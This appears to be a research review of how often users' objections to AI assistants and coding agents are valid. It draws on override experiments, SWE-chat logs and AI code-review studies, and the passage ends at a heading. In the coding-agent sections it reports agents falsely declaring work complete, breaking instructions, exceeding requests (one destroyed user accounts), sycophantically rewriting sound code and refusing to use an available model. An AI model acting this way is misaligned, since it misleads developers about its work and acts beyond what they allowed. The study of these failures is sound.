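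Random mistakes would instead raise the figure. If 30 of 100 objections are valid and a judge mislabels one in ten of both the valid and the invalid ones, it will accept 27 valid objections and 7 invalid ones, for a measured share of 34%. The two kinds of error could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either is.

Two LLM judges can agree and still be wrong, because both can miss the same error. Their agreement also depends on what they read. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classify failures from the conversations themselves, the judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when both worked from a short report listing labels that three models had already assigned. The judges probably agreed more partly because they were reading the same report, and any mistake in it could have misled both.

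Human judges also disagree. In *WildFeedback* (2024), human annotators who judged whether users were dissatisfied had a kappa of only 0.54 with one another, and a GPT model had a kappa of 0.50 with them. That task takes little knowledge of the subject compared with judging who is right about a tax rule or a line of code, so the kappa of 0.52 between Huang's two judges is unsurprising. It is still too low to estimate the share to within a few points.

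### How many objections would a sound count need?

A sound count would start from a random sample of objections, with only one from each conversation so that a persistent user doesn't count several times. Graders would assess the disputed answers mixed in with undisputed ones, without seeing the users' replies, because reading a complaint primes people to find fault. They would need to look up facts and run code, and be free to answer "can't tell". This is slow work, since Potts and Sudhof found that reviewing a single WildChat conversation thoroughly can require extensive research.

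Collecting the objections is easier. Peng and colleagues found negative feedback in about 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat. In about a third of that feedback, the user alleges an error that an outsider could check. At those rates, finding 200 checkable objections would require searching about 3,500 follow-up messages.

If 30% of those 200 objections were valid, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points. With 100 objections it would be 9 points, and with 1,000 it would be 3. Huang's sample has about 175 objections after challenges. That is nearly large enough by this measure, so better grading would improve the estimate more than extra conversations would.

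Cases that graders can't settle could easily add more uncertainty than sampling error does. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check the planted errors, the annotators set aside 16 of 110 answers because they didn't know the subject well enough. If graders left the same proportion of 200 objections unsettled and found 30% of the rest valid, the true share of valid objections could be anywhere from 26% to 40%, before allowing for sampling error. Graders who specialize in the relevant subjects would narrow that range.

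Comparing subjects takes more data. If users were right in 30% of their objections in one subject and 40% in another, researchers would need about 350 graded objections in each subject to detect the difference reliably.

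## What share would error rates and users' alertness predict?

One can estimate the share of valid objections, without grading any of them, from three rates: how often the assistant is wrong, how often users object to its wrong answers, and how often they object to its right ones.

The calculation works like the earlier example of 100 answers, in which 8 of the 20 objections were valid. Let e be the error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-objection rate. Out of 1,000 answers, 1,000 × e are wrong and 1,000 × (1 − e) are right, so users make 1,000 × d × e valid objections and 1,000 × f × (1 − e) mistaken ones. Dividing the valid objections by the total cancels the 1,000:

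share valid = (d × e) / (d × e + f × (1 − e))

Dividing the valid objections by the mistaken ones gives a simpler expression:

valid / mistaken = (d / f) × (e / (1 − e))

Users' behaviour affects the share of valid objections only through the ratio of d to f. If users became twice as likely to object to both right and wrong answers, the number of objections would double, but the same share would be valid. If users couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, d and f would be equal, and the share of valid objections would equal the error rate.

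### An experiment on overriding AI answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people override right and wrong AI answers. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

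Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they overrode 7.3% of its correct answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones, and followed the rest.

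If each override counts as an objection, these rates give the following results:

| Error rate | Valid objections per 1,000 answers | Mistaken objections per 1,000 answers | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 101 | 37 | 73% |
| 20% | 40 | 58 | 41% |
| 10% | 20 | 66 | 24% |
| 4% | 8 | 70 | 10% |

The shares are calculated from unrounded counts. Only the 50% row is close to the experiment, where about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The other rows hold only if users would behave the same way with a better assistant. If they did, most objections would be valid only when the assistant got more than about 27% of its answers wrong.

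The rates are uncertain. At a 10% error rate, the share could be from 16% to 35%, if we take the least and most favourable ends of both confidence intervals.

Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who consulted ChatGPT and received a wrong answer rejected it for the correct answer 19.7% of the time and for another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. In about a quarter of these rejections, therefore, participants were right to reject ChatGPT's answer but still answered incorrectly.

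### Why a better model makes the average objection less reliable

Each row of the table assumes the same users but a more accurate assistant than the row above. When the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, valid objections halve because there are half as many errors to find. Mistaken objections rise from 58 to 66 because there are more correct answers to dispute.

A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast has the same problem. If the owner replaces faulty wiring and there are fewer fires, a larger share of the alarms will be for toast, even though the alarm works as well as before.

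Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly halves the share of objections that are valid. That share would be about 5% at an error rate of 2%, and about 3% at an error rate of 1%. Cutting the error rate by four-fifths, from 20% to 4%, would cut total objections by only about a fifth, from 99 to 78 per 1,000 answers. A developer who judged the assistant by the number of complaints would therefore greatly underestimate how much it had improved.

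### How often are current models wrong about easy facts?

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 70 factual questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. Two LLM judges rated 95.5% and 96.6% of the 980 answers correct, which puts the error rate at about 4%. A manual check of 50 answers was consistent with the judges' ratings. If users objected to these answers at Shaw and Nave's override rates, between 9% and 12% of the objections would be valid, depending on which judge's ratings are used.

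The study mainly concerned how models respond to disagreement, so its simulated users challenged every answer, right or wrong. Only about 4% of their challenges to factual answers were therefore valid. Real users who overrode answers at Shaw and Nave's rates would be right more often, but about nine in ten of their objections would still be mistaken.

The 4% applies to short factual questions with one correct answer. Alnasser and colleagues could not calculate an equivalent figure for explanations and advice. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none could search the web. The newest assistants probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but people ask them much harder ones.

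### Does the formula match other experiments?

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants used a decision aid that was right 87% of the time. They agreed with it in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials where it was wrong. They therefore overrode it in 13% of all trials, and the aid was wrong in about 29% of those. Shaw and Nave's rates also predict 29% for an aid that is wrong 13% of the time.

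Such a close match is partly luck. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, where a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, the same rates predict that 48% of overrides would be valid, but only about 32% were. For the WildChat disputes in which the assistant contradicted the user, they predict 51%, while the first judge's labels give 31%. The formula is just arithmetic, so these differences mean that people in other settings are better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

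The ratio also varied widely within Shaw and Nave's work. In their second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In their third, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Group | Overrode wrong answers | Overrode correct answers | Share valid at a 10% error rate |
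|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 24% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 13% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% | 9% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 15% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 38% |

Participants given 30 seconds did slightly worse than if they had objected at random, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave scored unanswered questions as incorrect. Participants who received payment and feedback overrode twice as many wrong answers as the comparison group, and fewer correct ones. The first experiment's 24% is the highest of the three groups that had neither time pressure nor payment, so it may be somewhat too high.

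On the other hand, Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, whereas a person at home can look up the answer, which is one of the best ways to spot a mistake. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes, for example by comparing it with other online sources. If users check carefully before objecting, their objections might be valid about as often as those of the paid group. But checking "sometimes" may mean checking rarely, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

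### How much do the assumptions matter?

Using these override rates to predict objections in chat assumes that people object to answers in the same way as they override them, that they object equally often on easy and hard questions, and that they don't change their behaviour as they come to trust a model. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the overall error rate at 10%.

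| Assumption changed | Detection rate | False-objection rate | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 7.3% | 24% |
| Users object as they do in chat after the assistant contradicts them | 23.8% | 19.3% | 12% |
| Users object twice as often on hard questions | 33.9% | 8.4% | 31% |
| Users who trust the model overlook more of its errors | 8.4% | 7.3% | 11% |

### Overriding an answer and objecting to it

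Objecting in a chat takes more effort than overriding an answer in an experiment, and some users leave without objecting. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study of 16 people, inexperienced users often abandoned a conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback.

The share of valid objections wouldn't change if users kept some disagreements to themselves, as long as they were equally likely to voice correct and mistaken ones. If only one in five people who would override an answer in an experiment objected to it in chat, there would be about 17 objections per 1,000 answers instead of 86, but 24% would still be valid. The share would rise if users objected only when they were sure, and fall if they objected mainly to defend their own opinions.

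The 12% in the table comes from the rates at which Huang's real users pushed back when the assistant contradicted them. It is probably too low for chat in general, since these users had their own claims to defend.

However, people who have already committed to an answer can sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In the first conversation, when the model disagreed with them, they rejected 43% of its false claims and 16% of its true ones. That ratio of 2.7 is almost the same as the 2.8 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, those rejection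 rates would make 23% of objections valid.

The students had been very confident about the questions in these first conversations. On the questions where confidence was lowest, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between how often the students accepted true and false claims. Objections from users who accept true and false claims about equally often would be valid about as often as the assistant was wrong.

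People may also notice an error without acting on it. In an experiment with *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its ratings and with 10% of its correct ratings. If 10% of the ratings were wrong, 33% of the experts' disagreements would be valid. But the experts rarely revised their own ratings afterwards, so a count of changed decisions could miss many of the errors that people noticed.

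### When users object more on hard questions

The formula uses one error rate for all questions, but models make more mistakes on hard ones. If users also object more on hard questions, their objections will be concentrated where they are most likely to be valid.

For example, suppose an assistant answers 800 easy questions and gets 4% wrong, and answers 200 hard questions and gets 34% wrong. It makes 32 errors on the easy questions and 68 on the hard ones, an overall error rate of 10%. If users object at Shaw and Nave's rates on easy questions and at twice those rates on hard ones, they make 34 valid objections and 75 mistaken ones. Valid objections are then 31% of the total, up from 24%.

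Users might instead object less often on hard questions, because they may feel less able to argue about them. Jones and colleagues found that the less confident students were in their original answer, the more easily the AI changed their minds. If users objected half as often on hard questions as on easy ones, the share would fall to 18%.

As models improve, their errors could become harder to notice as well as rarer. Experts using *EduPanel* caught 55% of planted errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. With the same 10% false-alarm rate and a 10% error rate, 38% of disagreements would be valid if all the errors were large and 24% if they were all small. If better models mostly stop making obvious mistakes, the share of valid disagreements will fall faster than in the table for Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

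### When users learn to trust a model

Jones and colleagues also tested how an AI's track record affects people's trust in it. In one experiment, the AI was either right in four conversations in a row or wrong in all four, and then argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 33% rejected the AI's false claim if it had a good record, compared with 79% if it had a bad one.

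The 11% in the table assumes that Shaw and Nave's detection rate falls in the same proportion while the false-objection rate doesn't change. This is an extreme case, because few people start out with an assistant that is wrong four times in a row. The assistant's track record also made no significant difference when students received no feedback. Chat users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so their trust may depend little on how accurate the assistant has been.

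Trust in an AI can also grow over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people's agreement with an AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over a month. But this overall rise doesn't show whether people became less likely to dispute right answers, wrong answers or both.

People who trust a model should also dispute fewer of its correct answers. When Jones and colleagues gave students feedback and an AI that was always right, the share who rejected its answer when they disagreed with it fell from 20% in the first conversation to 5% in the fourth. Each figure is based on only about 20 students. If trust cut the false-objection rate by the same three quarters, as well as lowering the detection rate, 34% of objections would be valid at a 10% error rate, more than if trust had no effect.

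Research on searching for rare things also suggests that both rates fall. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When cancerous cells were rarer, students missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same pattern in baggage screening.

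One explanation is that people need stronger evidence before reporting something they expect to be rare. In a standard model of this, users feel some suspicion about every answer, more on average about wrong ones, and object when their suspicion passes a threshold. If they raised that threshold until they disputed 3% of right answers instead of 7.3%, they would dispute about 10% of wrong ones instead of 20.2%. At a 10% error rate, the share of objections that are valid would rise from 24% to 28%.

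The effect would be larger if users objected to fewer right answers without missing more errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted correct advice more often when the automation was more reliable, but rejected wrong advice just as often. Earlier studies had generally found that people also accept more wrong advice from more reliable automation.

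Even so, the false-objection rate would have to fall a lot to offset the effect of a better model. With Shaw and Nave's rates, 41% of objections are valid at a 20% error rate. To keep that share at 41% with the same detection rate, users would have to dispute only 3.2% of right answers at a 10% error rate and 1.2% at a 4% error rate, down from 7.3%.

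## Are developers right when they push back on coding agents?

A coding agent is an AI system that works directly on a software project. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can read and edit files, run commands and test their own work, sometimes taking many steps before they report back to the developer.

Disputes with a coding agent should be easier to settle than most disputes in chat, because the developer can run the code. If the agent says a login page works, the developer can open the page and see whether it crashes. Logs of coding sessions also hold more evidence than chat logs, including the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and often the code the developer kept. Researchers have used these logs to count developers' objections and sort them by what went wrong, but no one appears to have counted how many were valid.

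### Objections after almost half of prompts

*SWE-chat* gathers its sessions from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves a transcript of each session and links it to the resulting commits (saved changes to the project's code). The second version of the collection, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts.

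Claude Code sessions made up about 69% of the data. In those sessions, developers pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent after another 4.5%. The researchers divided pushback into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing").

Some of these messages don't claim that the agent made a mistake. The researchers used a small language model to classify the messages and told it to also count changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as corrections. An agent that had written the tests the developer requested did nothing wrong. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, defines pushback more narrowly, excluding messages that add information the agent could not have had.

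The classifier also makes mistakes. On 100 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand, it told pushback from other messages correctly 79% of the time. If it was equally accurate on both kinds of message, the true rate of pushback would be about 43%, close to the published figure, because missed pushback and false flags would nearly cancel out. But about a quarter of the messages it flagged would not be pushback, which would matter to anyone who used them as a sample of objections.

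The collection leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent wrote, because those sessions produce no commit. Many of those developers presumably had good reason to complain, so the logged objections may be valid less often than objections to coding agents in general.

### What went wrong in 16,118 episodes

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and coding agents. The sessions came from an earlier version of SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory. A GPT model described each breakdown, with supporting quotations from the session. The same model then discarded descriptions that the quotations didn't support and labelled the remaining 16,118 episodes.

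| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a one-column database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared ten tasks complete just before a feature failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test with the wrong expected answer |
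| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Denied that files named in an error message existed |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Joined two commands with a symbol that the system didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

Tang and colleagues also labelled the causes. In 36.5% of episodes the agent failed to follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause applied, in 15.4% the developer's request had left out something important, and in 11.1% the agent acted before learning enough about the project. They couldn't determine the cause in 26.9%. These figures are less reliable than those for what went wrong. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the model matched their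 final labels 72% of the time.

There is no label for cases where the developer was mistaken. The closest is the one for incomplete requests, but even there the developer's complaint counts as a sign that the agent did something wrong. If a developer objected to correct code, the model would have had to choose a label that faults the agent or mark the cause as undetermined.

In sessions where developers worked from the command line, as most do with Claude Code, Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with pushback after 46 of every 100 prompts in SWE-chat. One breakdown can include several objections, and the model was instructed to record only problems that materially held the developer up. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the pushback is routine steering.

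### Does a real breakdown mean that the agent was wrong?

To test their method, Tang and colleagues had two experts review 200 of the episodes the model had kept. The experts judged 93% to be genuine breakdowns. Tang and colleagues define a breakdown by the developer's objection, so this figure doesn't measure how often the objections were valid.

For example, suppose an agent correctly says that a function returns its results in no particular order, but the developer insists they are always sorted and tells the agent to remove the sorting step it added. The quotations show the developer rejecting the agent's work, so the episode could pass as a genuine breakdown even though the agent was right. The model's instructions treat explicit pushback as strong support for keeping an episode. They mention cases where the agent's reasoning was sound, but only those where the developer's later message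 doesn't contradict it.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that developers were wrong in the 46% of descriptions that the model discarded. That step was meant to catch the model's own errors from the first pass:

- About 39% of the discarded descriptions criticised the agent when no developer had visibly objected. The model had, for example, decided for itself that the agent should have asked before editing a file.
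- Another 36% claimed that the agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the chat log.
- Most of the rest depended on facts about the project that the log didn't contain, or came from sessions that ended before the agent could finish.

If no developer objected, discarding the description is not evidence about whether developers' objections are valid. In other cases, the developer may have been right, but the log didn't contain enough evidence to confirm it. For instance, an agent might claim to have updated a file, and the developer might reply that the file hadn't changed. Without a record of the edit, neither the model nor a human reader could determine who was right.

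The rest of the conversation rarely helps establish whether the developer was right, because it usually doesn't show how the problem ended. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back.

### Which objections are hard to get wrong?

Some kinds of objection leave much less room for error than others.

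A developer who reports that a program crashes is nearly always right that something is wrong, but the agent may not have caused it. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent declared a feature complete, and the developer then got an error about a missing database column. The agent had probably omitted the column, but the same error can appear if a developer hasn't yet applied an update to their own copy of the database.

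It can also be unclear whether a failing test or the code it checks is wrong. In another example, an agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961, but the developer's existing code returned 1936. Tang and colleagues judged that the test was wrong. If the code had been wrong instead, a developer who told the agent to fix the test would have been mistaken.

Complaints about a broken instruction are also hard to get wrong, because the instruction is usually in the transcript. If the developer wrote "don't touch the configuration file" and the agent edited it, anyone can confirm the violation. A developer might misremember what they wrote or give contradictory instructions, but contradictions seem rare. Tang and colleagues attributed only 0.11% of episodes to inconsistent instructions.

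However, their label for broken instructions is broader than it sounds. In their main example, an agent destroyed user accounts by changing some settings. They say the agent should have inferred that it must not do this, which implies that the developer hadn't said so explicitly. The developer was surely right to object, but a reader couldn't prove that from the transcript alone.

About 55% of the episodes involved a broken instruction, a false report about the agent's own work, or both (the sum of the two shares minus their overlap). If the labels are right, the developer's complaint in more than half of the episodes was of a kind that is usually valid. The share of valid objections among all pushback could be quite different, because these are the objections that left the clearest evidence.

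Developers are more likely to be wrong when they explain why something failed. An objection with a wrong diagnosis is still valid if the agent's work was faulty, but not if the dispute is about the diagnosis itself. For example, if an agent correctly blames a slow page on a large image and the developer insists that the database query is the cause, the objection is invalid.

When a developer and an agent disagree about a software library, either may be relying on outdated knowledge. Libraries change, and the developer may remember how a function worked two versions ago. Tang and colleagues describe agents that refused to use an available AI model because their knowledge was out of date. The documentation for the installed version, or a short test, will usually settle the disagreement.

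Objections about design are the hardest to classify as right or wrong. "This is overcomplicated" may be good advice, but no test can confirm it, and two experienced developers may disagree about it. If a researcher counted these objections as valid whenever the code wasn't what the developer wanted, nearly all of them would qualify. Many would be rejected if the researcher also required most experts to agree with the developer.

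### Why developers say they step in

Many objections seem to be about intentions and design rather than crashes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they intervene. They could choose several reasons:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
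| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These percentages are shares of developers, not of objections. A developer who intervened once because of a risky command and a hundred times because of a misunderstanding would count once for each reason. Developers also reported only what they believed had happened, so someone who wrongly thought an agent had misunderstood the task would give the same answer as someone who was right.

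The survey suggests that developers often object without running anything. To review an agent's code, 63% of developers compared it with the requirements and 56% read through the changes, but only 38% relied on automated tests. Reading can reveal that the agent changed the wrong file, but it is less reliable for finding bugs. About half said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

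In the same survey, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said that agents often produced plausible but incorrect output. If errors are this common, developers' objections should be valid more often than objections in chats about easy facts, where current models are wrong only about 4% of the time.

### When developers reject an AI's code review

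Researchers have studied developers' reasons more closely in code review, where an AI comments on a proposed change and the developer can reject the comment. The AI is usually criticising the developer's code instead of writing its own, so the developer has something to defend, like the chat users whose views an assistant contradicted. These developers' objections may therefore be valid less often than objections to an agent's code.

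Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a popular AI code reviewer, to which a developer had replied. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the remaining 7.3% led to a discussion with colleagues. A GPT model sorted the 17,500 rejections by the reason the developer gave:

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
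|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write the code another way | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem or was doing so | 4.7% |

Lin and colleagues count the comment as invalid in 58.0% of rejections, including those where it was true but outside the purpose of the change. If only false comments count, the share is between 43% and 48%, depending on how many of the repeated comments were false.

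All of these figures assume that the developers' stated reasons were true. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that some code could load pages forever, and the developer replied that the server prevented this. The developer was probably right, but Lin and colleagues list the comment as a false alarm without reporting that they tested the server. If developers sometimes dismiss real bugs as false alarms, fewer than 43% of the rejections were valid by this standard.

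The sample is also selective, because developers replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments. Those who agreed could fix the code without replying, and those who thought a comment was silly could ignore it. Lin and colleagues had the model label a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or asked a colleague about it, so some questions that only expressed doubt probably count as rejections.

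The share of rejections in which developers called the reviewer's comment invalid fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month over the two years of the study, as one would expect if the reviewer was making fewer mistakes.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions of AI review comments that developers had left unresolved. In many of them the developer had accepted the comment or postponed the work. In 260, the developer disputed the comment, dismissed it or defended the existing code. How many of those 260 claimed that the AI was wrong depends on where one draws the line:

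- In 79 discussions (30%), developers said that the comment was incorrect or that the code already contained the fix.
- Adding the 37 in which developers said the code was behaving as intended brings the share to 45%.
- Adding a further 27 in which developers disagreed with the suggestion or thought it unnecessary brings it to 55%.

Developers' replies vary in the quality of their evidence as much as in their wording. One developer wrote that the check the AI wanted was four lines above, which anyone could confirm by looking at the code. Another replied, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". That developer may also have been right, but the reply includes no evidence that a researcher could check.

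*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 64% of developers' replies to AI review comments they hadn't acted on defended the code as correct or preferred. Developers can prefer their own solution even when the AI's comment is correct, so this doesn't show how often the AI was wrong. Many of the AI's mistakes may come from facts it couldn't access. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect comments to the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project.

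The results are close to those from the AI paper reviewer, where 45% of votes against a comment were valid if a vote counts as valid only when the comment was mistaken. However, the researchers in that study classified the reasons for the votes without relying on the users' explanations.

### How often do experts reject good code?

One way to test developers' judgement is to show them code that other experts have already approved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 PRs written by AI and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which.

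The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of the changes. Many of these disagreements were probably small. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so roughly half of the changes they rejected were nearly acceptable.

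These results allow a rough estimate of how many rejections of AI code were valid. The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed automated tests. Suppose they accepted 50 out of 100, rejected every bad change, and rejected 32% of the good ones, the same share as for the human changes. Then about 74 of the changes were good, because 68% of 74 is 50. The maintainers would have wrongly rejected 24 good changes, so 26 of their 50 rejections, or slightly more than half, would be valid. If they accepted only a third of the changes, about three quarters of the rejections would be valid.

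METR's maintainers judged whether the code was good enough to accept, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean it contained a bug. They rejected some changes for poor style and others for failing to solve the problem. The estimate also depends on only 47 human-written changes, some of which may have had flaws that the original reviewers missed.

### Can tests or later commits settle the dispute?

Automated tests are more consistent than people, but they can miss real problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected 27 code changes that the researchers' standard labelled correct. The researchers examined the reasons for these rejections and found that 24 described a real defect. In 18 cases the project's official fix had the same defect, and in 5 the defect was outside what the task had asked for. Of the other three rejections, one described a defect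 that didn't occur and two couldn't be verified. If a developer raised the same 24 defects, a researcher who relied on the correctness labels would count all 24 objections as mistaken, even though the developer was right.

Later commits are weaker evidence of whether developers are right. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, mainly because developers deleted the rest. Deleted code isn't necessarily wrong, since a developer may have changed plans or mistakenly asked the agent to replace code that worked.

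The agent's reaction isn't reliable evidence either, because coding agents tend to do what developers ask. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents asked to improve code that was already sound kept modifying it, and none of the models declined at first.

Researchers could better check an objection by restoring the project to its state when the developer objected and testing the developer's specific claim. Much of the technology already exists. SWE-chat replays an agent's edits to trace which lines survive, and *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions into repeatable tasks. It scores whether the final code is correct separately from how many corrections the simulated user made. Researchers would instead need to score the code just before a correction to find out whether that correction was valid.

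This would work best for failure reports, since a program that crashed for the developer should usually crash again in the same conditions. To check whether the agent ignored instructions, a reader could compare the developer's earlier messages with the agent's edits. Several experts would still have to judge complaints about design, and METR's results suggest that even experienced maintainers would often disagree.

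## How does the share depend on the subject and on whether the answer can be checked?

The share of valid objections could be higher or lower for arithmetic than for history. Users can check a bill's total with a calculator, but they have no such proof that an assistant has misjudged the causes of a war, so their objections about arithmetic might be valid more often. However, assistants also make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, which leaves users fewer errors to object to and could lower the share.

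### Checkability and difficulty

Checkability is how easily the user can test an answer, and difficulty is how likely the assistant is to get it wrong. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Working out that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes a while, but multiplying the two numbers to confirm it takes seconds. Other answers, such as a detail from a book, are easy for an assistant trained on that book but almost impossible to check for a user who doesn't own it.

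When users can check an answer, they catch more errors and dispute fewer right answers, so the detection rate rises and the false-objection rate falls. Both changes raise the share of objections that are valid, as does the higher error rate on difficult questions. But answers that are easy to check often come from questions that are easy for the assistant, so a lower error rate can offset the effect of easier checking.

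Suppose an assistant adds up restaurant bills and gets 1% of them wrong. It also solves hard chemistry problems and gets 40% wrong. Users check the bills with a calculator, and object to 80% of the wrong totals and 2% of the right ones. They can't do the chemistry, so they guess, and object to 40% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

For every 1,000 bills, users would make 8 valid objections and 20 mistaken ones, so 29% would be valid. For every 1,000 chemistry problems, they would make 160 valid objections and 240 mistaken ones, so 40% would be valid. Their objections would be right more often in chemistry, where they are guessing, than in arithmetic, where they are checking. Changing one thing at a time gives:

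| | Assistant wrong 1% of the time | Assistant wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Users can check the answer** | 29% of objections valid | 96% |
| **Users can't check the answer** | 1% | 40% |

The numbers above are invented, but people who can't check an answer can do about as badly as guessing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants said whether they could solve each problem, saw an AI's answer and judged whether it was right. Half the answers were wrong by design. Participants who saw an answer with no explanation rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

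The published percentages for this group imply the following counts:

| Could the participant solve the problem? | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 11 of 18 | 0 of 17 | 100% |
| Might solve it with more time | 21 of 47 | 25 of 50 | 46% |
| Could not solve it | 12 of 31 | 13 of 29 | 48% |

All 11 rejections by people who knew the answer were valid, but with so few, the true share could be as low as about 72%. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did no better than people who couldn't solve it at all, so being able to check an answer seems to help only people who actually check it.

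If the AI had been wrong 10% of the time instead of 50%, about 9% of the rejections from people who couldn't solve the problem would have been correct.

Explanations increased the share of rejections that were valid. When participants could read the AI's full reasoning, they rejected 25% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. When they read arguments for and against the answer, they rejected 32% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the AI's answers were wrong, 17% of rejections would be valid with the reasoning and 15% with the two-sided arguments, compared with 11% for the answer alone. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 17% and 15% means little.

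*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats the verifiability of errors as a separate dimension of a model's quality and tests it on maths and factual questions. But its raters are language models, so it can't show what people would notice.

Users can check some answers only when it is too late to object. Jones and colleagues point out that advice about money, diet or careers may take a long time to prove right or wrong, and that the result usually has several causes.

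### ChatBench: answering questions alone and with an AI

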